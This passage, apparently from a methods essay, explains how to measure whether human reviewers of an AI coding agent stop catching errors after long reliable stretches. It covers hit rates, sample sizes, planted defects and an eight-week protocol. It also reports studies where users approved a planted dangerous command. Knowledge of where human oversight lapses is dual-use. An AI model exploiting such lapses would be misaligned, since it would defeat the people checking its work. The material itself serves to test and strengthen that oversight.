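The art study gives better evidence of a trade-off, because the trade-off appears among people doing the same task. Participants who were more accurate after wrong advice (higher CP⁻) tended to be less accurate on the 19 cases with correct advice (correlation −0.419). The correlation was stronger for Δ⁻ (−0.613), but that one could arise without any trade-off. People who know little about art have few correct answers to lose, so their Δ⁻ can be close to zero even if they follow all the advice, and they may also do worse on the cases with correct advice.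 The CP⁻ correlation is more convincing because people who know more about art should do better on both sets of cases, which would make the correlation positive. Since it is negative, it suggests that the people who resisted bad advice also gave up some of the benefit of good advice. Among the dermatologists the correlations were weaker.

How much overseers should resist an AI's advice depends on how often the AI is right. Correct advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 3.1 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7.1. The AI in the study was right 79% of the time, and its advice raised their accuracy by one point overall. If they responded the same way to a less accurate system, its advice would lower their overall accuracy once the system was right less than about 69% of the time.

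For the code reviewer, the drawbacks of resistance are queries about correct changes and the extra time spent on them. A team that raises its late hit rate from 50% to 70% but queries a third of all correct changes may not catch enough additional errors to justify the delay.

### Which measures to report together

For a single failure, testers should report the hit rate and number of people for both the early and late groups. They should also report the false alarm rates, calculated from equal numbers of verified correct outputs, and the hit rate of reviewers who saw the same error without the agent's summary. They can then give d′, d_a for several values of s, and the criterion. Finally, they should report how many of the people who missed the error had opened the relevant lines, and how long each group spent on correct outputs.

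For a lasting failure, testers should also report the survival curve, the share of overseers who had not noticed the failure by the end, and the average number of wrong outputs approved before the first flag. FR is an optional summary score. Liu argues that such a score means little unless readers also know the task, the baseline, how the AI's reliability changed and how long the testers watched.

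Combining everything into a single score would hide the most useful differences. In *CRIDIT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a system that estimated people's trust in an AI by combining their acceptance of its outputs with their own ratings, and compared the result with an estimate of the AI's trustworthiness. After running it, they concluded that decisions about whether someone trusts an AI too much should be based on the underlying evidence rather than summary numbers.

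A short report on the code reviewers could therefore read as follows, using invented figures. After 20 correct changes, 32 of 40 reviewers (80%) flagged the deleted permission check, and they queried 10% of correct changes. After 2,000 correct changes, 26 of another 40 reviewers (65%) flagged it, and they queried 4%. d′ was almost the same in both groups, but in the second group d_a was 0.18 lower, with s at 0.65, and c was 0.68 rather than 0.22. Two of the eight reviewers who missed the error after 20 changes had never opened the file, compared with nine of the 14 who missed it after 2,000. The company would then have reason to look at why reviewers stop opening files before paying to retrain them in reading code.

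## How many overseers and failures the test needs

A first failure gives testers only one yes-or-no result per overseer, however long the reliable stretch before it. If 40 reviewers each check 2,000 correct changes and then one faulty change, testers get 80,000 decisions for estimating the false alarm rate but only 40 for estimating the hit rate.

In the invented results for the code reviewers, 32 of 40 (80%) caught the deleted permission check early and 26 of 40 (65%) caught it late. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 33 points to a rise of about 5, so the company can't rule out that six weeks of correct output made no difference. Even if the true fall were 15 points, a test of this size would produce a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time.

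### How uncertain one hit rate is

Suppose 12 of 20 reviewers catch the first failure. The hit rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. There would be a 2.5% chance of 12 or more reviewers catching the failure if the true rate were 36%, and the same chance of 12 or fewer catching it if the true rate were 81%.

This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Many textbooks give a simpler one, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), which relies on the bell curve. For 12 of 20 it gives 39% to 81%, which is close enough. But when all 20 catch the failure, as Thackray and Touchstone's students did early in their experiment, the simpler interval is 100% to 100%, which leaves no uncertainty, while the exact interval is 83% to 100%.

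Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 results, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer results it did so even less often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. For 12 of 20, the Wilson interval is 39% to 78%. The choice hardly matters in larger samples. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), with 264 hits in 300, the simple and Wilson intervals differ by half a percentage point at each end.

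*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives the margin of error for a sample of n people as at most about 1/√n. Estimating p(2,000) to within ten percentage points therefore takes about 100 reviewers, and estimating it to within five points takes about 400.

### How many people a comparison takes

To show a decline, testers have to compare an early group with a late one. They first choose the difference they want to be able to detect and the power, which is the probability of a statistically significant result if that difference is real. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives this formula for the number of people in each group:

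n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two expected hit rates. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For hit rates of 80% and 60%, n is

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 78.4

or 79 after rounding up. The slightly different formula in Hickey and colleagues' article gives 82, so about 80 people per group is a fair target.

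| Early hit rate | Late hit rate | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 50% | 25 |
| 80% | 60% | 79 |
| 80% | 65% | 136 |
| 80% | 70% | 291 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people the test needs, because the formula divides by the difference squared. A company with 50 reviewers could detect a drop from 85% to 50%, but few companies have the 582 reviewers needed to detect a drop from 80% to 70%.

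Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, advise planning a study to detect the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If the employer would change the reviewers' work only after a fall of 20 points, the testers don't need to detect a fall of 10. Naqvi and colleagues also warn against basing the sample size on published differences, because small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate an effect. For example, suppose the true hit rates are 80% and 60%. With 20 reviewers per group, the observed rates would usually have to differ by about 30 points to be significant. The test would find a significant fall only about 28% of the time, and would then usually exaggerate it by half or more.

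Detecting a decline takes fewer reviewers than measuring its size precisely. If two groups of 79 reviewers had hit rates of 80% and 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the decline would run from about 6 to 34 percentage points. Narrowing it to five points either side of the estimate would take about 615 reviewers per group.

It is harder still to tell whether reviewers have lost sensitivity or raised their criterion. Even if testers knew the false alarm rates exactly, the difference in d′ between two groups of 80 would have a standard error of about 0.21. They would need a fall in d′ of about 0.6 to have 80% power, which is the fall that occurs when hits drop from 80% to 60% and false alarms stay the same. They would probably miss a smaller loss of sensitivity.

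Testers can reduce the total reviewing time by putting more reviewers in the early group than in the late one. A reviewer in the early group reaches the failure after 20 changes, in less than half a day, while one in the late group takes six weeks. With 146 early reviewers, 60 late ones are enough to distinguish a hit rate of 80% from one of 60%. Even with an unlimited early group, the testers would still need 48 late reviewers, because the late hit rate has its own uncertainty.

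### What several planted errors per person add

Testers could get more results by giving each reviewer ten planted errors, but ten results from one person carry less information than one result from each of ten people, because a careful reviewer will tend to catch most of the errors and a careless one will tend to miss most of them. The correlation between results from the same person, ρ, is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the person's others, and 1 if each person catches all the errors or none.

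With m errors per person, testers need more results than the basic formula gives, by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten errors per reviewer and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* uses the same figures for a trial in which surgeons insert about ten electrodes into each patient. To distinguish 80% from 60%, testers would need 79 × 2.8, or about 221, results per group. Each group would therefore need 23 reviewers who see ten errors each, instead of 79 who see one each.

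Naqvi and colleagues call ignoring this correlation a common mistake. Testers who showed each of eight reviewers ten errors might count 80 results and think they had enough. With a ρ of 0.2, those results provide only as much information as about 29 independent ones.

The right value of ρ depends on how much overseers differ, and existing studies disagree widely. In the phone-screen experiment, Tan and colleagues found large differences in how readily people reported a decline. In their model, if a typical participant had a 50% chance of reporting one, a participant one standard deviation readier to report had an 87% chance, and one equally far in the other direction had 13%. By a rough calculation, that is a ρ of about 0.35. Airport screeners' results on inserted threat images imply a ρ of only about 0.02, perhaps because screeners all pass the same training and certification. This table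 shows the number of people per group for each value:

| Planted errors per person | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| 5 | 18 | 29 | 38 |
| 10 | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| 20 | 6 | 19 | 31 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic, because the formula assumes large samples and six people may not be typical of the rest. At the higher values of ρ, most of the gain comes from the first few errors. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) show in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that each group must contain more than n × ρ people, however many results each person provides. For a ρ of 0.2, that means at least 16 people (79 × 0.2 = 15.8).

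The same limit applies if testers assign whole teams to the early or late failure, so that colleagues can't warn each other. Hemming and colleagues describe a trial of support for breastfeeding mothers that had only 20 midwifery teams per group. The researchers wanted to detect a rise from 40% to 50%, which would take 385 women per group without clustering. If ρ within teams was 0.07, they needed more than 385 × 0.07 ≈ 27 teams per group, so 20 teams would have been too few no matter how many women each team included.

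### Why later errors answer a different question

The design effect corrects the amount of information, but it doesn't account for the fact that reviewers who reach a fifth error have already seen the model fail. With ten planted errors in 2,000 changes, the combined hit rate measures how often reviewers catch errors when they meet one every three working days, rather than after six weeks without one.

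Driving researchers face the same choice. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* explains that repeating a failure gives a more reliable estimate of how drivers respond, but that drivers may become highly practised at handling the few kinds they keep seeing.

The problem also arises in studies of inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on a task overlook something unexpected in plain view. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) argues that only the first unexpected object tests whether unprepared people notice it, because afterwards they keep some attention free for the next one. The paper criticises a study in which 51 chiropractic students viewed X-rays, three of which contained a hidden gorilla. The published results don't include a separate figure for the first gorilla, so Hults and colleagues could infer only that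 either 80% or 90% of the students missed it.

For *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) recruited 25,000 people online, since each person could give only one result. They also learned more from each person by asking a second question. In their first experiment, 29% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual when a red line appeared. When asked which side the line had been on, 64% of these people answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Testers could ask reviewers who missed the failure which of two files it was in, before letting them look again. If these reviewers did better than chance as a group, they would have taken in something about the failure without flagging it.

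Although later errors don't help to estimate p(n), they are still useful for comparing kinds of error and for scoring individual reviewers.

### How many errors an individual score needs

A company may also want to know which reviewers need help. The first failure can't tell it, because one miss says very little about one person. A score based on many planted errors can, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives its reliability. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

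r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

To go from a reliability of 0.7 to 0.9, k must be

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1) = 3.86

At the European airport, screeners needed 93 inserted images for a reliability of 0.7 in the first half-year. For a reliability of 0.9, the formula gives 93 × 3.86, or about 359. Buser and colleagues used the same formula to calculate their figure of 357, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence for the formula.

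Their real test of the formula used observed results. They randomly split each screener's results into two halves, calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed, and repeated this 10,000 times. They did this for halves of 5 to 50 images. Given the agreement at 25 images, the formula correctly predicted the agreement at the other sizes. A company can use the same method on its own planted errors to estimate how many it needs.

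A test with one planted error has a reliability of ρ, the same ρ used in the design effect. The airport figure of 93 images for a reliability of 0.7 implies that ρ is about 0.024. At that value, 20 planted errors would give a reliability of about 0.33, so two thirds of the variation in reviewers' scores would be due to chance. If ρ were 0.2, the same 20 errors would give a reliability of 0.83. Large differences between reviewers therefore make individual scores more reliable, but they also mean that comparing groups takes more reviewers.

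### A model of the decline

Comparing two groups shows whether detection falls, but not how p(n) changes in between. To estimate the curve, testers can assign reviewers to several lengths of stretch and fit a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no result:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(n) + person + error

P is the probability that a particular reviewer flags a particular error after n correct outputs, and β₁ is the change in its log-odds each time n grows tenfold. If reviewers catch 85% of first failures after 20 correct changes and 50% after 2,000, β₁ is about −0.87. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the odds of detection by 0.42, so the predicted detection rate after 200 changes is 70%.

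The "person" term allows some reviewers to be better than others at every length, and the "error" term allows some errors to be harder to catch. Together they make this a mixed model. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that test items, like people, are treated as a random sample because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about all items of a kind, not only the few they used. A test with one deleted permission check shows how well reviewers catch that deletion. Ten different errors, each shown to eight reviewers in each group, better support a claim about serious errors in general.

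With only one result per reviewer, the statistical model can't separate differences between people from chance, so testers have to leave out the person term. If they include later errors, they should put it back and add a term for whether the reviewer has already encountered an error. Otherwise β₁ would combine the effect of a long error-free stretch with the effect of having seen the agent fail.

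Tan and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the phone-screen reports, with a term for person. They recorded whether each person had reported a decline by trials 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which turned 720 scenarios into 3,600 observations. But someone who has reported a decline by trial 40 has also reported it by trial 60. The model has no term for the scenario, so it treats these overlapping observations as more independent than they are. Its confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

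No simple formula gives the sample size for most mixed models. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) recommends simulation. Testers choose plausible values for β₁ and for how much reviewers and errors vary, then simulate a thousand sets of results and analyse each one as planned. If 800 of the thousand show a significant decline, the power is 80%. Testers should repeat this with different numbers of reviewers and errors, and with a smaller decline than they expect.

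### Assignment, dropout and a plan fixed in advance

Before the work begins, a computer should randomly assign how long the model stays reliable for each reviewer. If managers chose who would see the failure late, they might pick the people they could spare for six weeks, who may differ from the rest. Random groups can still differ by chance, but the confidence interval accounts for this.

Some reviewers will drop out before a late failure. Hickey and colleagues divide the required number by the share of people likely to remain. If 20% drop out, the required 79 becomes 79/0.8, or 99. Testers should also allow for reviewers they have to exclude because the agent makes an accidental error. Even if only one change in 20,000 is wrong after checking, about 10% of reviewers will receive a faulty one within 2,000 changes, which raises the starting number to about 110.

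Recruiting extra reviewers replaces the results lost to dropout but doesn't remove bias, because the early group finishes in hours and loses almost nobody. Suppose 100 reviewers start the long stretch, 20 leave, and 48 of the remaining 80 (60%) catch the failure. Without dropout, the hit rate would have been between 48% (if none of those who left would have caught it) and 68% (if all of them would have). Testers should report this range. When each person receives several planted errors, dropout also leaves some people with fewer results than others. This raises the design effect, according to a formula in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*. If reviewers average ten results each with a standard deviation of five, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 3.3, compared with 2.8 if everyone had exactly ten.

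Preregistration matters because testers can analyse the same results in many ways. For example, they could choose whether to count a worried comment as a detection and whether to exclude reviewers who suspected a test. If they tried five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they would have a 23% chance of finding at least one "decline" when nothing had changed. They should record the main measure, the number of reviewers, the exclusions and the statistical model before the first reviewer starts. To keep reviewers from reading the plan, they can give an outsider a dated copy and publish it afterwards.

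### From six weeks to a year

A model fitted to six weeks of work will also produce a number for a year, but that number depends mostly on the shape the testers assumed. At 67 changes a day, a reviewer checks about 16,750 changes in 50 working weeks. Three curves that all pass through 85% at 20 changes and 50% at 2,000 give very different predictions:

| Assumed shape | Hit rate after 200 changes | Hit rate after 16,750 changes |
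|---|---|---|
| Log-odds fall equally with each tenfold increase | 70% | 31% |
| Log-odds fall equally with each additional change | 83% | Practically 0% |
| Detection has levelled off by 2,000 changes | Depends on how early it levels off | 50% |

A group at 200 changes can help testers choose between the first two shapes, but no group within the six weeks can show whether the decline stops afterwards. A confidence interval doesn't cover this uncertainty either, because it is calculated as if the chosen shape were correct. Over a year, the reviewers may also lose skills that they would keep for six weeks, and the company may replace the agent. Testers should report p(2,000) as the result for six weeks and run a longer test if they need a figure for a year.

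### What a team of ten can learn

Many companies have about ten reviewers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes a software tool for analysing small AI evaluations that reports no statistics at all for fewer than 15 results. That cutoff is partly a matter of judgement, and exact intervals remain valid for ten people. They are just very wide:

| Reviewers who catch the failure | 95% interval for the hit rate |
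|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |

If only two of the ten reviewers catch a serious error after six weeks, the company doesn't need a larger study before acting, because its reviewers probably miss close to half of such errors even in the best case. But if all ten catch it, that would not show that the team catches 85% of such errors.

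All ten overseers should encounter the failure late, after a long run of reliable work. If testers already know that fresh reviewers catch the error 85% of the time, six or fewer catches among the ten would be evidence of a lower rate, because a result that low would occur only about 5% of the time if the rate were still 85%. The chance of such a result would be 83% if the true late rate were 50%, but only 35% if it were 70%. Part of any gap may still come from the warning that only the fresh reviewers received.

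Splitting the team into five early and five late reviewers would be much worse. With true rates of 85% and 50%, the testers would have only about a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. Even ten per group is very few. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine of ten people without image guidance noticed a stray surgical clip, while only two to four of ten did in each of four groups with guidance. The difference between nine and four falls just short of significance on an exact test (p = 0.057).

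Similar companies could combine their results, as Hickey and colleagues suggest for medical centres with too few patients. Eight teams of ten could pool 80 late results if they used equally difficult errors and the analysis allowed for differences between teams.

One team of ten reviewers is too small to show how detection declines as the model's reliable stretch gets longer. Divided among three stretch lengths, the team would have only three or four reviewers at each. Even if all three reviewers at one length caught the failure, the true detection rate there could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. The testers also can't reuse the same ten people at another length.

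## A worked design for reviewers of an AI coding agent

Testing 80 reviewers per group for eight weeks is expensive, so designers should first read existing studies of how people oversee coding agents. These studies show which checks people run, how often they approve an agent's actions, and how both change with experience. The findings can help designers decide what to hold constant and what to record.

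### The checks that programmers run

In the main study of *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the 36 participants described their Python skills as intermediate. Each used an agent to write six short functions. Two of the functions were correct, two failed an automated check that came with a comment exposing the fault, and two passed the checks despite a silent defect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

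Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers recorded an outcome, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect:

| Function | Silent defect | Check that reveals it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges back-to-back classes too | Two classes that share an exact boundary | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One person who attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
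| Find each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Readings in the wrong order | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats capitals as different when sorting | The same tag with and without capitals | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

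Participants' average confidence hardly varied between functions, staying between 3.8 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. It was 4.1 for the class-times function, where 11 of 12 people failed to fix the defect. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of all failures.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but they often left out the one check that would have exposed the fault. For instance, rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show that the code ignored refunds, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 29 of the 43 failures, participants did no check specific to the function. In five others they tested for the wrong problem, in another five they misread the evidence on their screen, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A code reviewer only has to flag a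 defect, so the closer figure for code review counts those last four as successes, which gives 32 of 71, or 45%.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. In between, the researchers showed them how their first solutions had performed, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. Practice may have helped too.

The researchers also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. Vigilance may fade after a single success, but only six people faced the second situation, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

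### How often people approve an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

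An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. The rejected plans don't prove that users are checking for danger either, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the experiment tested responses to a first failure, and its sample was far larger than most.

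The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized how many requests came before the dangerous one. If it didn't, people who click through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50, and the 5% would partly reflect who was still in the sample. Anthropic also doesn't report the testers' false alarm rate, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. It published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Since 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, a long run of safe requests can't explain most of the misses.

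Supervision also changes over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users oversee the agent differently and have not necessarily stopped overseeing it. That is plausible, but a person who no longer approves each step has to interrupt to correct anything, so more interruptions needn't mean closer attention. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

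People describe themselves as more careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. In the full sample of 115, 74% said they manually review the agent's changes. These self-reports can't replace a log of what reviewers open.

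Records of code review have produced conflicting results. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes to open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, requests for changes halved and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the study had no measure of code quality, and the agents were updated during the period, so reviewers may have approved more changes because the code was better. Planting a defect removes that doubt, because the experimenter knows that the code is faulty.

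*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers from the same collection of records with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, which Awan attributes to wider trends in software development. If a test compared reviewers in March with reviewers in May, such a trend could look like the effect of a reliable agent. The early and late groups should therefore be given the defect to review in the same week.

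### The eight-week protocol

The design mainly compares 80 reviewers who encounter a serious defect in their first week with the agent and 80 who encounter it in their eighth. A third group of 80 also encounters it in the eighth week, but after seven weeks of work that included planted errors. With groups of this size, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 60%.

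The test needs 240 reviewers, more than most companies have, so 20 companies take part. They all use the same open-source program for customers' records, and the agent writes changes to that program. Each company lends 15 reviewers, for a total of 300, which leaves enough if a fifth drop out. Reviewers spend about half of each day on the agent's changes and the rest on their usual job, so that other work competes for their attention. Most will have used coding agents before, so the test measures how much eight weeks with this agent adds to any trust they already have in such agents.

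| | Early group | Late group | Planted-error group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 7 | Usual job, none of the agent's changes | 875 correct changes | 849 correct changes and 26 planted errors |
| Week 8, Monday | 25 correct changes | The same 25 | The same 25 |
| Week 8, Tuesday and Wednesday | 49 correct changes and the defect | The same 50 | The same 50 |
| Week 8, Thursday and Friday | 50 correct changes | The same 50 | The same 50 |

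Because the early group starts seven weeks after the others, all 240 people see the same changes in the same week. Early reviewers see the defect after 25 to 74 correct changes, and late reviewers after 900 to 949, so the test estimates p(n) for n of about 50 and about 925. The delay also makes dropout more equal, since all three groups will lose people who change jobs during those seven weeks. It can't equalise dropout among people who find the reviewing tedious.

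**Daily load.** Reviewers get 25 changes a day, which takes a little over four hours at ten minutes each. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, so a much heavier load would leave too little time for careful work. A much lighter load could make reviewers look better than they are in practice. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey in which 45% of engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the main bottleneck in delivering software. A company running the test for its own use should match the daily load to its own review queue.

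**Accuracy of the other changes.** Two people independently check each of the 1,000 changes before the test. They leave in harmless blemishes, such as clumsy names, but no errors in what the code does. This check is needed only once because everyone reviews the same changes, but a serious error that both people miss would reach all 160 long-term reviewers.

The defect is a change by the agent that removes the check on who may open a customer's record. The agent's summary doesn't mention the removal, and the change passes all the automated tests. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, so a defect that failed a test would be much easier for reviewers to catch. All three groups get the same defect.

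In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the agents wrote. If reviewers normally see comments from an AI reviewer, the testers should run that reviewer on the faulty change beforehand and choose a defect it misses. Otherwise the test would only show whether people read the AI reviewer's warnings.

Reviewers in the third group get three planted errors per 100 changes until the end of week seven. The errors include passwords in log files and wrongly rounded payments, but no missing permission checks, so that reviewers don't learn to look for the defect that counts toward the result. No reviewer learns which errors they missed until the test is over.

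**Randomisation.** Before anyone starts, a computer randomly assigns five of each company's 15 reviewers to each group. It also randomly picks the defect's position among the 50 changes on Tuesday and Wednesday, separately for each reviewer. The reviewers' managers and the staff who answer reviewers' questions don't know the assignments. Shortly before starting, all reviewers get the same training on the program, using changes written by people.

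**Logs.** The software records each reviewer's decision, the reason for any query, the time taken, which files they opened and whether they ran a check that could reveal the defect. Here the obvious check is to sign in as a user without permission and try to open a record. Eye tracking and heart-rate monitoring aren't worth the cost or the intrusion, since neither reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones in *Looks Fine to Me*. Typing and mouse movement can mislead. When participants in that study caught a defect, they had spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed one, probably because they were reading.

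The primary outcome is whether a reviewer detects the defect before approving the change. A reviewer detects it if they query or reject the change and give the missing permission check as a reason. Two people who don't know the reviewer's group score the reasons. An uneasy comment followed by approval counts as a miss. If a reviewer approves the change but comes back to it by Friday, the testers report that separately as a late detection.

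The test ends for everyone on Friday of week eight. Nobody compares the groups before then, and the testers can't add reviewers if a result narrowly misses significance. They stop early only if planted code leaves the test system, a serious accidental error reaches reviewers, or the work is harming the people doing it. In the first seven weeks, they can decide whether to stop without knowing anything about the main result, because no reviewer has encountered the defect yet.

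### Reading an invented result

The figures in this table are invented. They assume that exactly 80 people in each group finish.

| | Early | Late | Late with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the defect | 64 (80%) | 48 (60%) | 60 (75%) |
| 95% interval (Wilson) | 70% to 87% | 49% to 70% | 65% to 83% |
| Missed it without opening the file | 4 | 20 | 9 |
| Missed it after opening the file | 12 | 12 | 11 |
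| Monday's correct changes queried | 10% | 4% | 8% |

The late group's hit rate is 20 percentage points lower than the early group's. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/80 + 0.60 × 0.40/80) = 0.071

so the 95% confidence interval is 20 ± 14, or about 6 to 34 points. This is good evidence of a decline, but a company that would change its procedures only for a loss of at least 15 points could not be sure that it had one.

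The planted-error group did 15 points better than the late group, with an interval from about 1 to 29 points. This result is borderline, because a slightly more cautious test with a continuity correction gives a p-value of about 0.06. The planted-error group did 5 points worse than the early group, but the interval runs from 18 points worse to 8 points better. Planting errors may therefore have prevented most of the decline or only a little of it.

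Most of the extra misses came from reviewers who never opened the file. Of those who did open it, 84% caught the defect in the early group (64 of 76) and 80% in the late group (48 of 60). A loss of skill is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though the reviewers who still open files after eight weeks may be the most able, and their ability could hide a small loss.

The false alarm rates also suggest that reviewers had become less ready to query anything. The criterion c rises from 0.22 in the early group to 0.75 in the late group, while sensitivity, measured by d′, falls only from 2.12 to 2.00, well within its margin of error. If sensitivity is measured by d_a with an s of 0.65, the fall is larger, from 1.99 to 1.65, but could still be due to chance.

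#### Which explanations survive

Both groups reviewed the same defect in the same week, among the same changes, so a harder defect or an industry-wide trend can't explain the difference. The late group's seven extra weeks with the program can't explain it either, because they should have raised that group's hit rate.

Reviewers may have caught fewer errors because they were tired after eight weeks of reviewing. The planted-error group had the same workload and still caught 75%, which is evidence against fatigue being the whole explanation. But finding an error now and then may have made that group's work less tiring.

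The rarity of errors and trust in the agent both remain possible explanations. The planted errors taught reviewers both that errors were fairly common and that this agent made them, so either explanation fits the better hit rate in that group.

A fourth group could separate them. These reviewers would also get 25 changes a day for eight weeks, but 20 would come from the reliable agent and five from a second agent with a different name. Over the first seven weeks, the second agent's 175 changes would include the same 26 planted errors, and all 700 of the reliable agent's changes would be correct. In week eight, the defect would appear under the reliable agent's name.

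| Main cause of the decline | Expected hit rate in the fourth group |
|---|---|
| Errors are rare in the day's work | About 75%, like the planted-error group |
| Reviewers trust this particular agent | About 60%, like the late group |
| Eight weeks of reviewing is tiring | About 60%, but then planted errors should not have helped either, unless they made the work less tiring |

If tiredness still seemed a likely explanation, the testers could give another group of late reviewers a week off before week eight and see whether they caught the defect more often.

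Groups of 80 are too small for this question. If the true rates were 75% and 60%, the test would have only about an even chance of a significant result, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 149 people per group. The fourth group is worth adding only if the company would respond differently to rarity and to trust.

### Consent, containment and debriefing

Reviewers can agree to a test without knowing when it will happen. In the consent form, researchers should explain that the study is about how people review an agent's work, that some changes may contain deliberately planted errors, and that reviewers will learn the number and timing of these errors only at the end. They should also describe what the software records. All three groups get the same form. It may make reviewers more careful, but that is an acceptable drawback of not deceiving them about the study's purpose. Anthropic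 disclosed less to its testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour.

Employees may find it hard to refuse a manager's request, so outside researchers should do the recruiting, and they should not tell the company who declined or withdrew. An ethics committee should approve the plan first.

#### Keeping planted defects out of live systems

A planted defect is safest when it can't do anything. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command didn't run it. A code change is harder to fake because reviewers need to be able to run it, so in the eight-week protocol they work on a separate copy of the program with made-up customers and no connection to any company's live system.

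When a reviewer approves a planted error, the software silently replaces it with the correct version in that reviewer's copy of the code, so that the agent's later changes build on correct code. The testers also need to hide the faulty version from the agent, which might otherwise repair the defect or mention it in a later summary.

Two people keep a list of every planted error and store it outside the program's own files. The list has 2,320 entries, made up of 240 copies of the main defect plus 26 other errors for each of the 80 reviewers. At the end, before anyone reuses code from the test, the testers should compare every reviewer's copy with a clean reference version to confirm that each error is gone.

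#### What to tell reviewers afterwards

In the following week, the researchers tell each reviewer what they planted, when and why, and let them withdraw their data. They show each reviewer their own results in private. They should tell anyone who missed the defect that many others did too (32 of 80 in the invented late group).

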